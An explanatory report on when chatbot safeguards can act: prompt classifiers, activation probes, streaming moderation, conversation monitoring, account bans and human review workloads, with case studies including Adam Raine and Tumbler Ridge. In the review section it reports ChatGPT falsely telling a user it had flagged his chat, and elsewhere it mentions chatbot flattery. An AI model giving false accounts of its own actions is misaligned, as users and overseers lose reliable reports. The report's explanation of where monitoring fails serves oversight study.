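# When safeguards can act on AI output: during generation, across a conversation and after the fact

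## How an AI reply is produced and where safeguards can act

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write each reply on the spot using a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Most of what these models write is harmless, but some of it could help a person make a weapon or push someone in distress closer to self-harm, so the companies that run chatbots add safeguards. Some safeguards act before the model starts writing. Others act while the reply is appearing on the screen, or well after the user has read it, when an employee opens a conversation that software has flagged as worrying. When a safeguard can act depends on how the model produces a reply, and largely determines what the safeguard can achieve.

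The model is only one part of an AI product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Some safeguards are built into the model and others into the software around it, so a person who obtains only the model does not get all of them.

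### From the prompt to the screen

When a user sends a question, the product usually adds the earlier messages of the conversation and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the company, and passes everything to the model as one text. Software splits the text into tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. The model runs the tokens through many layers of calculation. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called internal activations, that represent features of the text so far. The model uses the final layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again to get the next one. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

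When a model has produced the first 100 tokens of a 500-token answer, the other 400 do not exist yet, so a check at that point can only estimate where the text is heading. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the "chain of thought", before the answer. The company may hide this reasoning from the user but can still inspect it.

Developers decide separately what the user sees and when. *Streaming API responses*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build its models into their own products, describes two options. By default, the service generates the entire reply before sending it. With streaming, the developer receives the text as the model writes it and can display the beginning while the rest is being generated. OpenAI warns that streaming makes moderation harder because unfinished text can be harder to evaluate. OpenAI also offers moderation scores, which are automatic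 ratings of whether a text is harmful, but these arrive only once the full output is available. An application that streams its replies and relies on those scores will therefore have displayed the whole text before it can detect a problem.

A model that writes 50 tokens a second finishes a 500-token reply, about 375 English words, in ten seconds. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares the speed of more than 250 models, lists similar speeds for GPT-6 Astra (51 tokens a second on its medium reasoning setting) and Claude Fable 5.1 (54 on its low setting). The fastest model on the list, Celeris-1, writes 1,581 tokens a second and would finish the same reply in under a second. An adult who reads 250 words a minute needs a minute and a half to read that reply, before spending any time judging it.

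No person can therefore review such a reply before the user sees it, unless the product delays it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise considers keeping a "human in the loop" often impractical where decisions happen very quickly, as in chat applications with millions of users. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI advises developers to have a person review outputs before anyone uses them wherever possible, above all in high-stakes fields and for computer code. A firm that drafts letters with a model can easily follow that advice. Waiting for a reviewer would make conversation with a general chatbot impractical, so staff review its replies afterwards, usually once software has selected which ones they should check.

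Reasoning delays the start of an answer. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra takes about eight seconds to begin its answer on its medium setting and almost six minutes on its highest. Automated checks on the prompt and the reasoning can run during that time without making the user wait longer. The time is less useful to a human reviewer because the answer has not been written yet.

### The points of intervention

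Before a model replies to users, developers train it to refuse harmful requests, but the trained model may still produce inappropriate text. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) therefore argue for further safeguards on both the input and the output.

The earliest of these safeguards acts on the prompt. A classifier, a model that scores text for a given kind of harm, can check the user's message before the main model starts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison of such classifiers made in partnership with the chip company NVIDIA, notes that an early block also saves the cost of running the main model. When a check finds a problem, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the model from responding, according to *How we identify problematic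 content on our services for individuals*. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder measure. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt that steer the reply, and it stops the model from answering only in a narrow set of cases. Any check on the prompt can miss an innocent-looking request that leads to a harmful answer.

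Once the model is running, its activations are a second source of evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, uses probes to read them. A probe is a small classifier that multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. It can do this at every token, and it adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations to write the reply. A probe needs access to those activations, which the company running the model has but a developer renting it over the internet normally does not.

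Safeguards can also act on the choice of the next token. The software that picks it can exclude candidates, even those to which the model assigns a high probability. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, lists tools that restrict a model's output to a fixed pattern or a set of predefined options. These constraints suit narrow tasks, such as filling in a form. They are imprecise in open conversation, because the same dangerous instructions can be worded in countless ways, using mostly ordinary words. For narrow tasks, developers can also avoid generating most text. OpenAI suggests answering a customer's question with the best-matching support article where possible, instead of generating a new answer.

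A safeguard can next check the partial reply. Cunningham and colleagues built a classifier that assesses the prompt alone, then reads the reply in batches of tokens as the model produces them, each time together with the prompt. If the classifier's score gets too high, the product can stop the reply. In the ten-second example, a classifier that reacts at the 300th token does so after six seconds, by which time a streaming product has shown the user six seconds of text. The product can delete the text, but the user may already have read or copied it.

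Developers can avoid this by checking the text before display. The product holds the reply, or part of it, until a classifier approves it. This adds some delay for every user, including the great majority who asked for nothing harmful.

The checks described so far each examine one exchange, so they can miss harm that shows only across several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a person who wants to steal a car. In one conversation the person asks how to reach the ignition switch of a car with a key cylinder, and in another which wires must touch to start it. Either question could come from a hobby mechanic. OpenAI gives the same reason in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) for looking for signs of planned violence within long conversations and across several conversations. Conversation-level monitoring judges many messages together, so it can begin only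 once there are enough to form a pattern. By then the user has received the earlier replies.

The last place safeguards can act is the user's account. After a violation, a company can warn the user, restrict or close the account, or disable the sharing of a conversation, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* adds that users can appeal. The company needs to be able to tell who the user is to take these measures. When someone uses a model through another firm's application, the model's provider may see only that firm's account. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a scrambled identifier for each user, so that it can trace abuse to one person without learning the person's name.

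Safeguards cannot act at every point in every setting. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and found that fifteen already use technology in commercial production. That rating assumes a company that wants the safeguards to work. Someone who can fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) can remove the controls inside it, though controls in the surrounding platform may survive. When a person downloads a model and runs it at home, there is no platform, so no company can read the conversation or close the account.

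### Prevention, interruption and response

Safeguards at these points can have three results. Prevention means the user never receives the harmful text. Interruption means the user receives part of it before the product cuts it off. Response is anything a company does after the user has the whole reply, such as a warning or a referral, which is a report of the user to the police or another outside body.

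| Point of intervention | Moment in the ten-second example | What a user of a streaming product has seen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Before the first token | Nothing | Prevention |
| Activations | While the model processes the prompt, then at each token | Nothing, or the text so far | Prevention or interruption |
| Choice of next token | At each token | The text so far | Prevention of the excluded wording |
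| Partial reply | Between 0 and 10 seconds | The text so far | Interruption |
| Before display | At 10 seconds, if the product holds the whole reply | Nothing, because the product does not stream | Prevention |
| Conversation | After several messages | All earlier replies | Response, and prevention of later replies |
| Account | Any time after the reply | The whole reply | Response, and prevention of further use |

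A safeguard's effect depends as much on how the product uses it as on the safeguard itself. The same classifier prevents harm if the product holds the reply until it has been scored, and interrupts harm if the product streams the reply as it is generated. If the classifier runs overnight on stored conversations, it can only prompt action after the fact. The value of an interruption also depends on the content. Half of a long technical procedure may be useless to the person who asked for it, whereas a single cruel sentence harms someone in crisis as soon as they read it.

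### Measuring a classifier

Almost all of these safeguards depend on a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes. A classifier usually produces a score, and the company sets a threshold above which the score triggers an action. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the classifier flags 30 replies, 16 of which are harmful. It has missed 4 harmful replies and flagged 14 harmless ones.

The classifier's recall, the share of harmful replies that it flags, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, is 16 out of 30, or 53%. The other 14 flagged replies are harmless, which makes them false positives. If the company raises the threshold, the classifier might flag only 12 replies, 11 of them harmful. Precision would rise to 92%, but recall would drop to 55% because the classifier misses nine harmful replies.

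Even plainly harmless questions can trigger false positives. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the writer describes asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and being switched to a less capable model. Anthropic had set strict filters because the underlying model was unusually good at hacking. By the time the article appeared, the question got a normal answer.

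Researchers disagree about whether missed harm or false positives matter more. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a test of 14 freely available classifiers on 79,331 samples, treats recall as the critical measure, on the ground that missing harmful content is the greater risk. Artificial Analysis thinks the balance depends on the product. In its view, more false positives should be accepted in a clinical tool or a child-safety system, while a few misses are tolerable in a creative-writing tool. The second view seems closer to how companies have to work, because the harm from a false positive depends on whether it triggers a second check, which takes a fraction of a second, or a ban, which takes away someone's account. When Cunningham and colleagues compared designs, they first limited the effect on ordinary users by setting thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1%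 of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then measured how much harm still got past.

Precision also depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose the classifier from the example keeps its 80% recall and still flags about 1.4% of harmless replies, but now only 20 replies in 10,000 are harmful. It catches 16 of those 20 but also flags about 143 harmless replies, so its precision falls from 53% to 10%. Anyone reviewing the flagged conversations would find nothing harmful in about nine out of ten.

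## How human review after a reply works and how much it can read

Staff who review a flagged conversation cannot take back a reply the user has already read, but they can stop the user from getting more help and, in rare cases, alert someone able to prevent violence.

### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI described its review process for ChatGPT in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Software first examines what people write and how they behave on the service. It uses classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering), blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Users can't replace this process by asking the chatbot to report a conversation. In a case Fortune (2025) reported, ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told a user that it had flagged his chat for human review.

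Trained staff then assess the flagged account or conversation. They read the flagged text and the conversation around it, and consider any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI limits the user information they can see and requires them to work in secure systems under confidentiality rules.

Suppose the flagged message is "He'll regret it on Friday." If the earlier messages develop a screenplay, the reviewer can dismiss the flag. If they describe a colleague's route home and a grudge against him, the reviewer can pass the case on for closer examination. In cases between these two, the reviewer can mark the flag as low priority, or find that the user broke the rules without posing a danger to anyone.

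Once reviewers decide that an offence merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI gives no figure for how long a flag waits before someone reads it, and that wait could be much longer than the time it takes to close an account. Users can appeal. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), since July 2026 parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence.

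OpenAI reserves deeper investigation for the small share of cases that suggest serious harm outside the chat. Investigators assess the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI contacts the police when it judges that a threat to other people is credible and imminent. A threat can meet this standard without the user naming a target, a weapon and a time. This lets investigators act when someone is guarded about a plan, but makes it hard for outsiders to predict which conversations OpenAI will report to the police.

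The test for notifying the police concerns danger to other people, and OpenAI has different measures for users who may harm themselves. ChatGPT shows them local crisis services and encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust. If the software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager, OpenAI may notify the parents without giving them access to the conversation. In April, OpenAI was also planning a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

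Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised OpenAI for sharing so little detail about this system. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI names the stages but does not give the number of reviewers, the share of flags they dismiss or the usual waiting time. Outsiders cannot judge how well the process works without those figures.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar process with fewer steps. Software detects possible violations, staff investigate patterns in an account, and the company can warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. The post does not explain how a reviewer handles a single flagged conversation, or how serious a danger must be before the company calls the police. A comparison of the two companies can therefore cover their tools and penalties, but not their reviewers' judgement.

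### Referrals to the police

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year, or a little over two a day. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If each referral concerned a different person, OpenAI referred roughly one user in 4.5 million over the three months.

OpenAI published almost nothing else about these referrals. It did not give the countries or agencies involved, the number of arrests or charges, or a total for any earlier quarter (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It also did not separate threats against particular people from broader plots. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had banned either.

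Without those details, the figure of 200 could have several explanations. Very few users may be planning violence, OpenAI may contact the police only when the evidence is strong, or the software and the reviewers may be missing people. The number of cases that investigators examined and decided not to refer would help to separate the first two explanations. Estimating missed cases would require checking conversations that the software never flagged.

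OpenAI also says that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, citing two news reports, one about a case in Brazil and one about a case in Florida. These examples, which OpenAI chose, show that a referral can lead to police action, but not how often it does or how often officers question someone who was never dangerous.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports to NCMEC, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, between January and June 2026. That is about 700 a day, more than 300 times the rate of police referrals in the following quarter. Part of the gap probably comes from the kind of evidence. Hash matching can recognise a known illegal image without any judgement of the user's intent, but a threat of violence can't be matched this way, so someone has to decide whether the user means it. OpenAI also received 28 emergency requests for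 user data from governments in those six months, which are separate from referrals because the authorities approached the company.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, as Constantin (2026) also notes in *ChatGPT teen safety*. The first edition will cover July to December 2026, with updates planned every six months. OpenAI intends to explain how it trains its systems to detect and respond to such problems, and to include anonymised examples and "relevant data". According to Rijo, it has not committed to publishing particular figures, such as referrals by country or the number of bans. Another total alone would add little, but outsiders could begin to judge the process from waiting times, the share of flags that reviewers dismiss and the share of appeals that succeed.

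### How many flags people can read

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" whose job is to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and who cannot keep up with the disturbing content. One member, Sarah, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

OpenAI counted about 2.63 billion consumer messages a day in June 2025. If reviewers spent ten seconds on each message and read for six hours a day, the job would take about 1.2 million people. Human review is possible only if software filters out nearly all of them first, so the number of reviewers a company needs depends mainly on how well the software filters messages.

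The daily message count is a real figure. The following values are assumptions, chosen to show how the arithmetic works, and OpenAI has not published its own:

- One message in 100,000 is serious, meaning that a reviewer would want to act on it.
- The classifier has a recall of 90%.
- It also flags 0.1% of harmless messages.
- A reviewer spends two minutes on each flag and reads for six hours a day.

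On these assumptions, users send 26,300 serious messages a day. The classifier catches 23,670 of them and misses 2,630. It also flags 0.1% of the roughly 2.63 billion harmless messages, which adds about 2.63 million false positives. The total is about 2.65 million flags a day, of which 0.9% are serious (the classifier's precision).

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag reads 180 a day, so reading every flag takes about 14,700 reviewers on duty each day. Since flags arrive at weekends too, a company whose staff work five days a week would need to employ about 20,600, before allowing for holidays or illness.

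A second automated stage can greatly reduce the number of flags people have to read. Suppose a slower, more capable model rereads each flagged message with the surrounding conversation, and passes on 90% of the serious messages but only 1% of the false positives. Reviewers would then receive about 47,600 flags a day, nearly half of them serious, and about 260 people could read them all. The table also includes a weaker second stage that passes on 5% of the false positives.

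| | One automated stage | Second stage passes on 5% of false positives | Second stage passes on 1% of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags for people to read each day | 2,650,000 | 153,000 | 47,600 |
| Serious messages among them | 23,700 | 21,300 | 21,300 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 14% | 45% |
| Recall of the whole process | 90% | 81% | 81% |
| Reviewers on duty each day | 14,700 | 850 | 260 |

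The second stage discards about 2,370 serious messages a day that the first stage had caught, so no person sees them. A company could set the second stage to discard fewer messages, but reviewers would then receive more harmless ones.

The review workload depends much more on the false positive rate than on how common serious messages are. If serious messages were ten times rarer, the single-stage workload would fall by less than 1%, because nearly all the flags come from harmless messages. If the classifier flagged 0.01% of harmless messages instead of 0.1%, the number of reviewers would drop from 14,700 to about 1,600. A company can therefore reduce its reviewers' workload most by reducing false positives.

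The 1% figure for the second stage may be too optimistic. The harmless messages that reach it are those the first classifier wrongly flagged, so they tend to look most like real threats, and a second model may well make the same mistake. Two minutes may also be too short to review a long conversation. At ten minutes a flag, even the best case in the table would need about 1,300 reviewers. Other factors reduce the work, such as when several flags come from the same conversation, as often happens, and one reviewer can deal with them together.

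OpenAI says that trained staff assess a conversation or account when its systems flag it. With a single classifier like the one in the example, that would take thousands of people. Either OpenAI's systems flag a far smaller share of harmless messages, or further automated stages sort what is flagged before staff read it. The reasoning models on OpenAI's list of detection tools could do that sorting.

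A shortage of reviewers quickly causes delays. Suppose the company in the best case has 200 reviewers on duty each day instead of 260. They read 36,000 flags a day while 47,600 arrive, so the backlog grows by 11,600 a day. After ten days it reaches 116,000, and a new flag waits more than three days for review. The wait keeps growing until the company hires more reviewers or sends them fewer flags.

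Sorting the queue by urgency gets the worst cases reviewed first if the software ranks them correctly. But reviewers who start with the most alarming messages may never reach a serious one that is mildly worded. Automatic measures bypass the queue. In October 2026, OpenAI announced one that lets ChatGPT end some chats that fixate on violence.

OpenAI's long-term plans would narrow the role of human reviewers further. Its post about a privacy dispute with The New York Times describes future encryption that would make users' messages inaccessible to everyone else, including OpenAI. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". This would protect almost everyone's privacy, but it would also make the systems' mistakes harder to find, because staff could no longer read a sample of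 unflagged conversations to check for missed problems.

### What human reviewers do well

The low precision in the example is a reason to keep people involved. If a company closed an account after every flag from the single classifier, it would act on about 111 harmless messages for each serious one. A person who reads the flagged message first can prevent most of those mistakes.

Much of human review is judging intent. OpenAI says it reviews flags in context because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". A novelist, a frightened relative and a person planning an attack may all ask about the same weapon, and a reviewer can look for details that distinguish them, such as a real name or a change in tone over several weeks.

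Reviewers still have only the text and the account's history, and users do lie to chatbots. OpenAI has published no error rate for its reviewers, so the claim that they judge intent better than its best models is plausible but untested in public. Human reviewers have one clear advantage in unusual cases, because an investigator can decide to look for evidence that nobody told the software to collect.

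For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts. It led to the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel that the accounts posting them were promoting. The institute's website carried academic work that the operators had copied and misattributed, as well as an index of national "sovereignty" that portrayed Russia favourably. The operators had tried to hide that they were Russian. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia.

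A classifier checking a single request might not have flagged it, since asking for a social media post about a research institute is ordinary. OpenAI could see the deception only after connecting the accounts with one another and with material outside ChatGPT. The campaign seems to have reached fairly small audiences, so the case is better evidence of what an investigation can uncover than of how much harm it prevents.

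Investigators also depend on someone deciding what to look for. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report published in Khaleej Times, describes how some users spent weeks or months in delusional conversations with ChatGPT. At the time, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and it did not see how widespread the problem was. More reviewers would not have helped much, because these conversations were not reaching them.

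People are also well suited to reviewing appeals. A banned user can supply facts that were not in the conversation, such as proof that they teach a course on terrorism, and a reviewer can check whether the explanation fits. OpenAI says it reviews appeals to confirm the outcome, but it does not specify whether a different reviewer handles them. An independent second reader would be more likely to notice a mistake. Appeals can correct wrongful bans but not failures to notice dangerous conversations, because the users in those conversations have no reason to complain.

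Each reviewer's decision also produces a label that records whether the flagged text was harmful, and developers can use these labels to train the next version of a classifier. Dismissed flags are especially useful because they are the harmless messages that the current version gets wrong. If many of them come from people discussing a violent video game, developers can add those examples to the training data so that the next version can learn to tell them from harmful messages. Because the workload depends so strongly on false positives, a small improvement could save reviewers a lot of reading.

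Human labels have played a part in ChatGPT's safeguards from the beginning. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that outsourced workers in Kenya helped make the chatbot less toxic by labelling examples of violent, hateful and sexually abusive text to train a detection tool.

Labels from flagged messages show the classifier's precision but not its recall, because they don't cover the messages it missed. Estimating recall requires reading unflagged messages. In the single-stage example, only about one unflagged message in a million is serious, so a reviewer reading 180 random ones a day would need about 5,600 working days to find one. It is more practical to concentrate on messages that scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely, but this will still overlook any harm to which the classifier gives a very low score.

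### People who read chats to improve the model

Some people read ChatGPT conversations to judge the quality of its replies, rather than to look for dangerous users. Cox reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for this work, which uses prompts from real users and sometimes whole conversations. The contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several ChatGPT replies. Among other things, this work trains the chatbot to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

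Safety reviewers open a conversation because its content or the account's behaviour triggered a flag, and their decision can lead to the user losing the account or being visited by the police. The contractors choose tasks from a dashboard, do not see the user's name, and assess ChatGPT's answers instead of the user's conduct. Their instructions tell them to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns", so they could bring a worrying conversation to light, but only by luck. OpenAI set up the programme to improve replies, not to search for threats, so these hundreds of contractors should not be counted as extra capacity for the safety team.

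OpenAI told Cox that it runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, before contractors see them. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss details. Some tasks also show contractors a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes the part of the world where the person may live. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

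Many users probably do not expect either kind of reader. Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself. After an investigation by Canadian privacy regulators, OpenAI committed to telling users that people may review their chats and that the company may use them for training, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. OpenAI also agreed to advise users against sharing sensitive information.

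## What happened in conversations that were flagged

A flag changes nothing for the user until a person or another piece of software acts on it. The delay between a dangerous message and an effective response has four parts:

- Time to detect runs from the first message that shows danger to the flag. It depends on the classifier and on how many messages it needs before a pattern emerges.
- Time to reach a reviewer runs from the flag until a person opens it. It depends on the number of reviewers and on how many other flags are waiting.
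- Time to decide runs until the company settles on a measure. It depends on the company's rules and on how clear the evidence is.
- Time to take effect runs until the measure changes what the user or someone else can do. A ban can lock an account within seconds, but a parent has to read an alert, and police officers have to find the person.

Suppose a user writes a threat and a classifier flags it within a second. The flag sits in a backlog for three days, a reviewer then takes ten minutes to refer the case, and officers visit the next day, about four days after the threat. Having enough reviewers to clear the backlog would save three days, compared with at most half a second from doubling the classifier's speed.

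Any of the four parts may also never end, which makes speed at the other steps useless. The software may miss the message, nobody may open the flag, the company may decide not to act, or a banned user may carry on under another account.

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show where this process can fail, but not how often it does. Two became public after people died, one after a nonprofit ran a test, and one after an arrest. Companies rarely publish their successes, such as an alert that led parents to get help in time.

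### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for risk during the conversations. By their count, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

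If these figures are right, OpenAI's software detected the danger months before Adam died. Even a 90% threshold, which would have excluded 354 of the flagged messages, would have left 23 for someone to read. The rising weekly count was a further warning that did not depend on any single score being correct.

The software also made at least one serious mistake, according to the complaint. It gave the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, a score of 0% for self-harm risk. A reviewer who saw only that score, and not the flags from the previous months, would have had no reason to open the conversation.

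According to OpenAI documentation cited by the Raines, the software detects self-harm with up to 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure of missed cases because it also counts the harmless messages that a classifier correctly ignores. If two in every 1,000 messages concern self-harm, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.8% of the time.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, despite the flags. They point out that ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted text, but say that in May 2024 OpenAI told the model never to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed suicide. On their account, OpenAI could have interrupted these conversations but chose not to.

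The New York Times found that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm, so human review probably offered no way around that choice. Software could flag a message at once, but if there was nobody to send it to, the message would never reach a reviewer, however good the classifier was.

ChatGPT's own replies were a weaker safeguard in conversations as long as Adam's. The complaint quotes an August 2025 post in which OpenAI acknowledges that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. The Raines also compare two sets of OpenAI test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% of the time over several turns.

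OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that the full chat history supports this and that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The filing also cited messages in which he said he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI also argued that his "misuse" of the product contributed to the harm and that users under 18 need a parent's consent, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*.

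OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement that ThePrint published, he objected to the argument that Adam broke the terms of use by talking to the chatbot in the way OpenAI had programmed it to talk.

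Both sides' counts could be correct, since a chatbot can direct someone to help 100 times while 377 flags go unread. OpenAI's count is mainly relevant to what caused the death, while the Raines' count is mainly relevant to whether anyone at the company had a chance to step in.

No trial has settled either question. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists suits by the Raines and Allan Brooks, among others. Brooks's long delusional exchange with ChatGPT has become a test case for conversation-level monitoring.

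Lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expect them to join the same proceeding, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. On 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

### Tumbler Ridge

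On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its abuse detection flagged it for "furtherance of violent activities". Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that the company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police at the time. OpenAI decided that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so, an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and contacted the police only after the shooting.

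Detection worked here, and the case reached people with the authority to act about eight months before the attack. According to The Standard, The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. More reviewers or a better classifier would probably not have changed that decision, because staff had already seen the danger and disagreed about whether it justified a referral.

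OpenAI may have applied its threshold correctly in June 2025, since an attack eight months away is hard to call imminent. If so, the problem is the threshold itself, because someone can form a credible plan long before carrying it out, and that is when police have the most time to intervene. OpenAI defended its high threshold by saying that alerting the authorities more broadly could cause unintended harm.

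It is also uncertain what the police would have done with a report. They had previous contacts with the attacker about her mental health, so they might have taken a warning from OpenAI more seriously because they could compare it with their own records. But those contacts had not prevented the attack, and one more report might not have either.

The ban was the only measure OpenAI took in June, and it did not keep her off the service. She had a second ChatGPT account, which the company found only after the attack. A ban keeps a person out only if the company can recognise them when they return. If it can't, the software has to start detection again without the history that led to the first flag.

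In another case, a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May. She feared that he would return to ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Such an order prevents the company from restoring the account, but someone still has to notice if he opens another.

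Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa after the company's decision became public. On 26 February OpenAI said that, under its changed policy, it would now refer messages like the attacker's to the police. It also promised further steps to meet the government's concerns, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The referral rules OpenAI described in April are consistent with that statement because they do not require the user to spell out a plan.

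It is easy to write a rule that catches a case whose outcome is already known. To judge the new rule, outsiders would need to know how many other accounts from 2025 it would have sent to the police, and how many of those users never hurt anyone.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI aims to send its alerts to the parents of teenagers with linked accounts within an hour. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates products for children, tested this in the summer of 2026, before and after OpenAI launched a version of the chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. It published the results in October.

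Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes two kinds of test. In the first, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and played one of four invented teenagers in crisis. One was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. Some conversations lasted five minutes or less and others up to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures. In the second, testers sent hundreds of prompts over several weeks from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline.

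| Accounts | What testers sent | Alerts | When they arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | Explicit disclosures for up to an hour | 0 | None arrived |
| One account, before the launch | 990 prompts, 541 calling for a crisis resource | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| One account, after the launch | 450 prompts, 251 calling for a crisis resource | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

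Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history, so they can't be relied on to catch a teenager's first disclosure, however explicit. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it updated a help page to say so. The testers checked and found that some of their new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and they stood by their interpretation.

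OpenAI's explanation covers only part of the result, because some accounts linked for longer than three hours also produced no alert. Without a count of each group, it is hard to tell how much it explains. The conclusion about history is also less certain than the finding that no alerts came. The accounts that produced alerts were paid and had been in use for weeks, while the new accounts were free, and either difference might matter. A better test would use accounts that had been linked for weeks but used only for homework, then have the invented teenager disclose a crisis for the first time.

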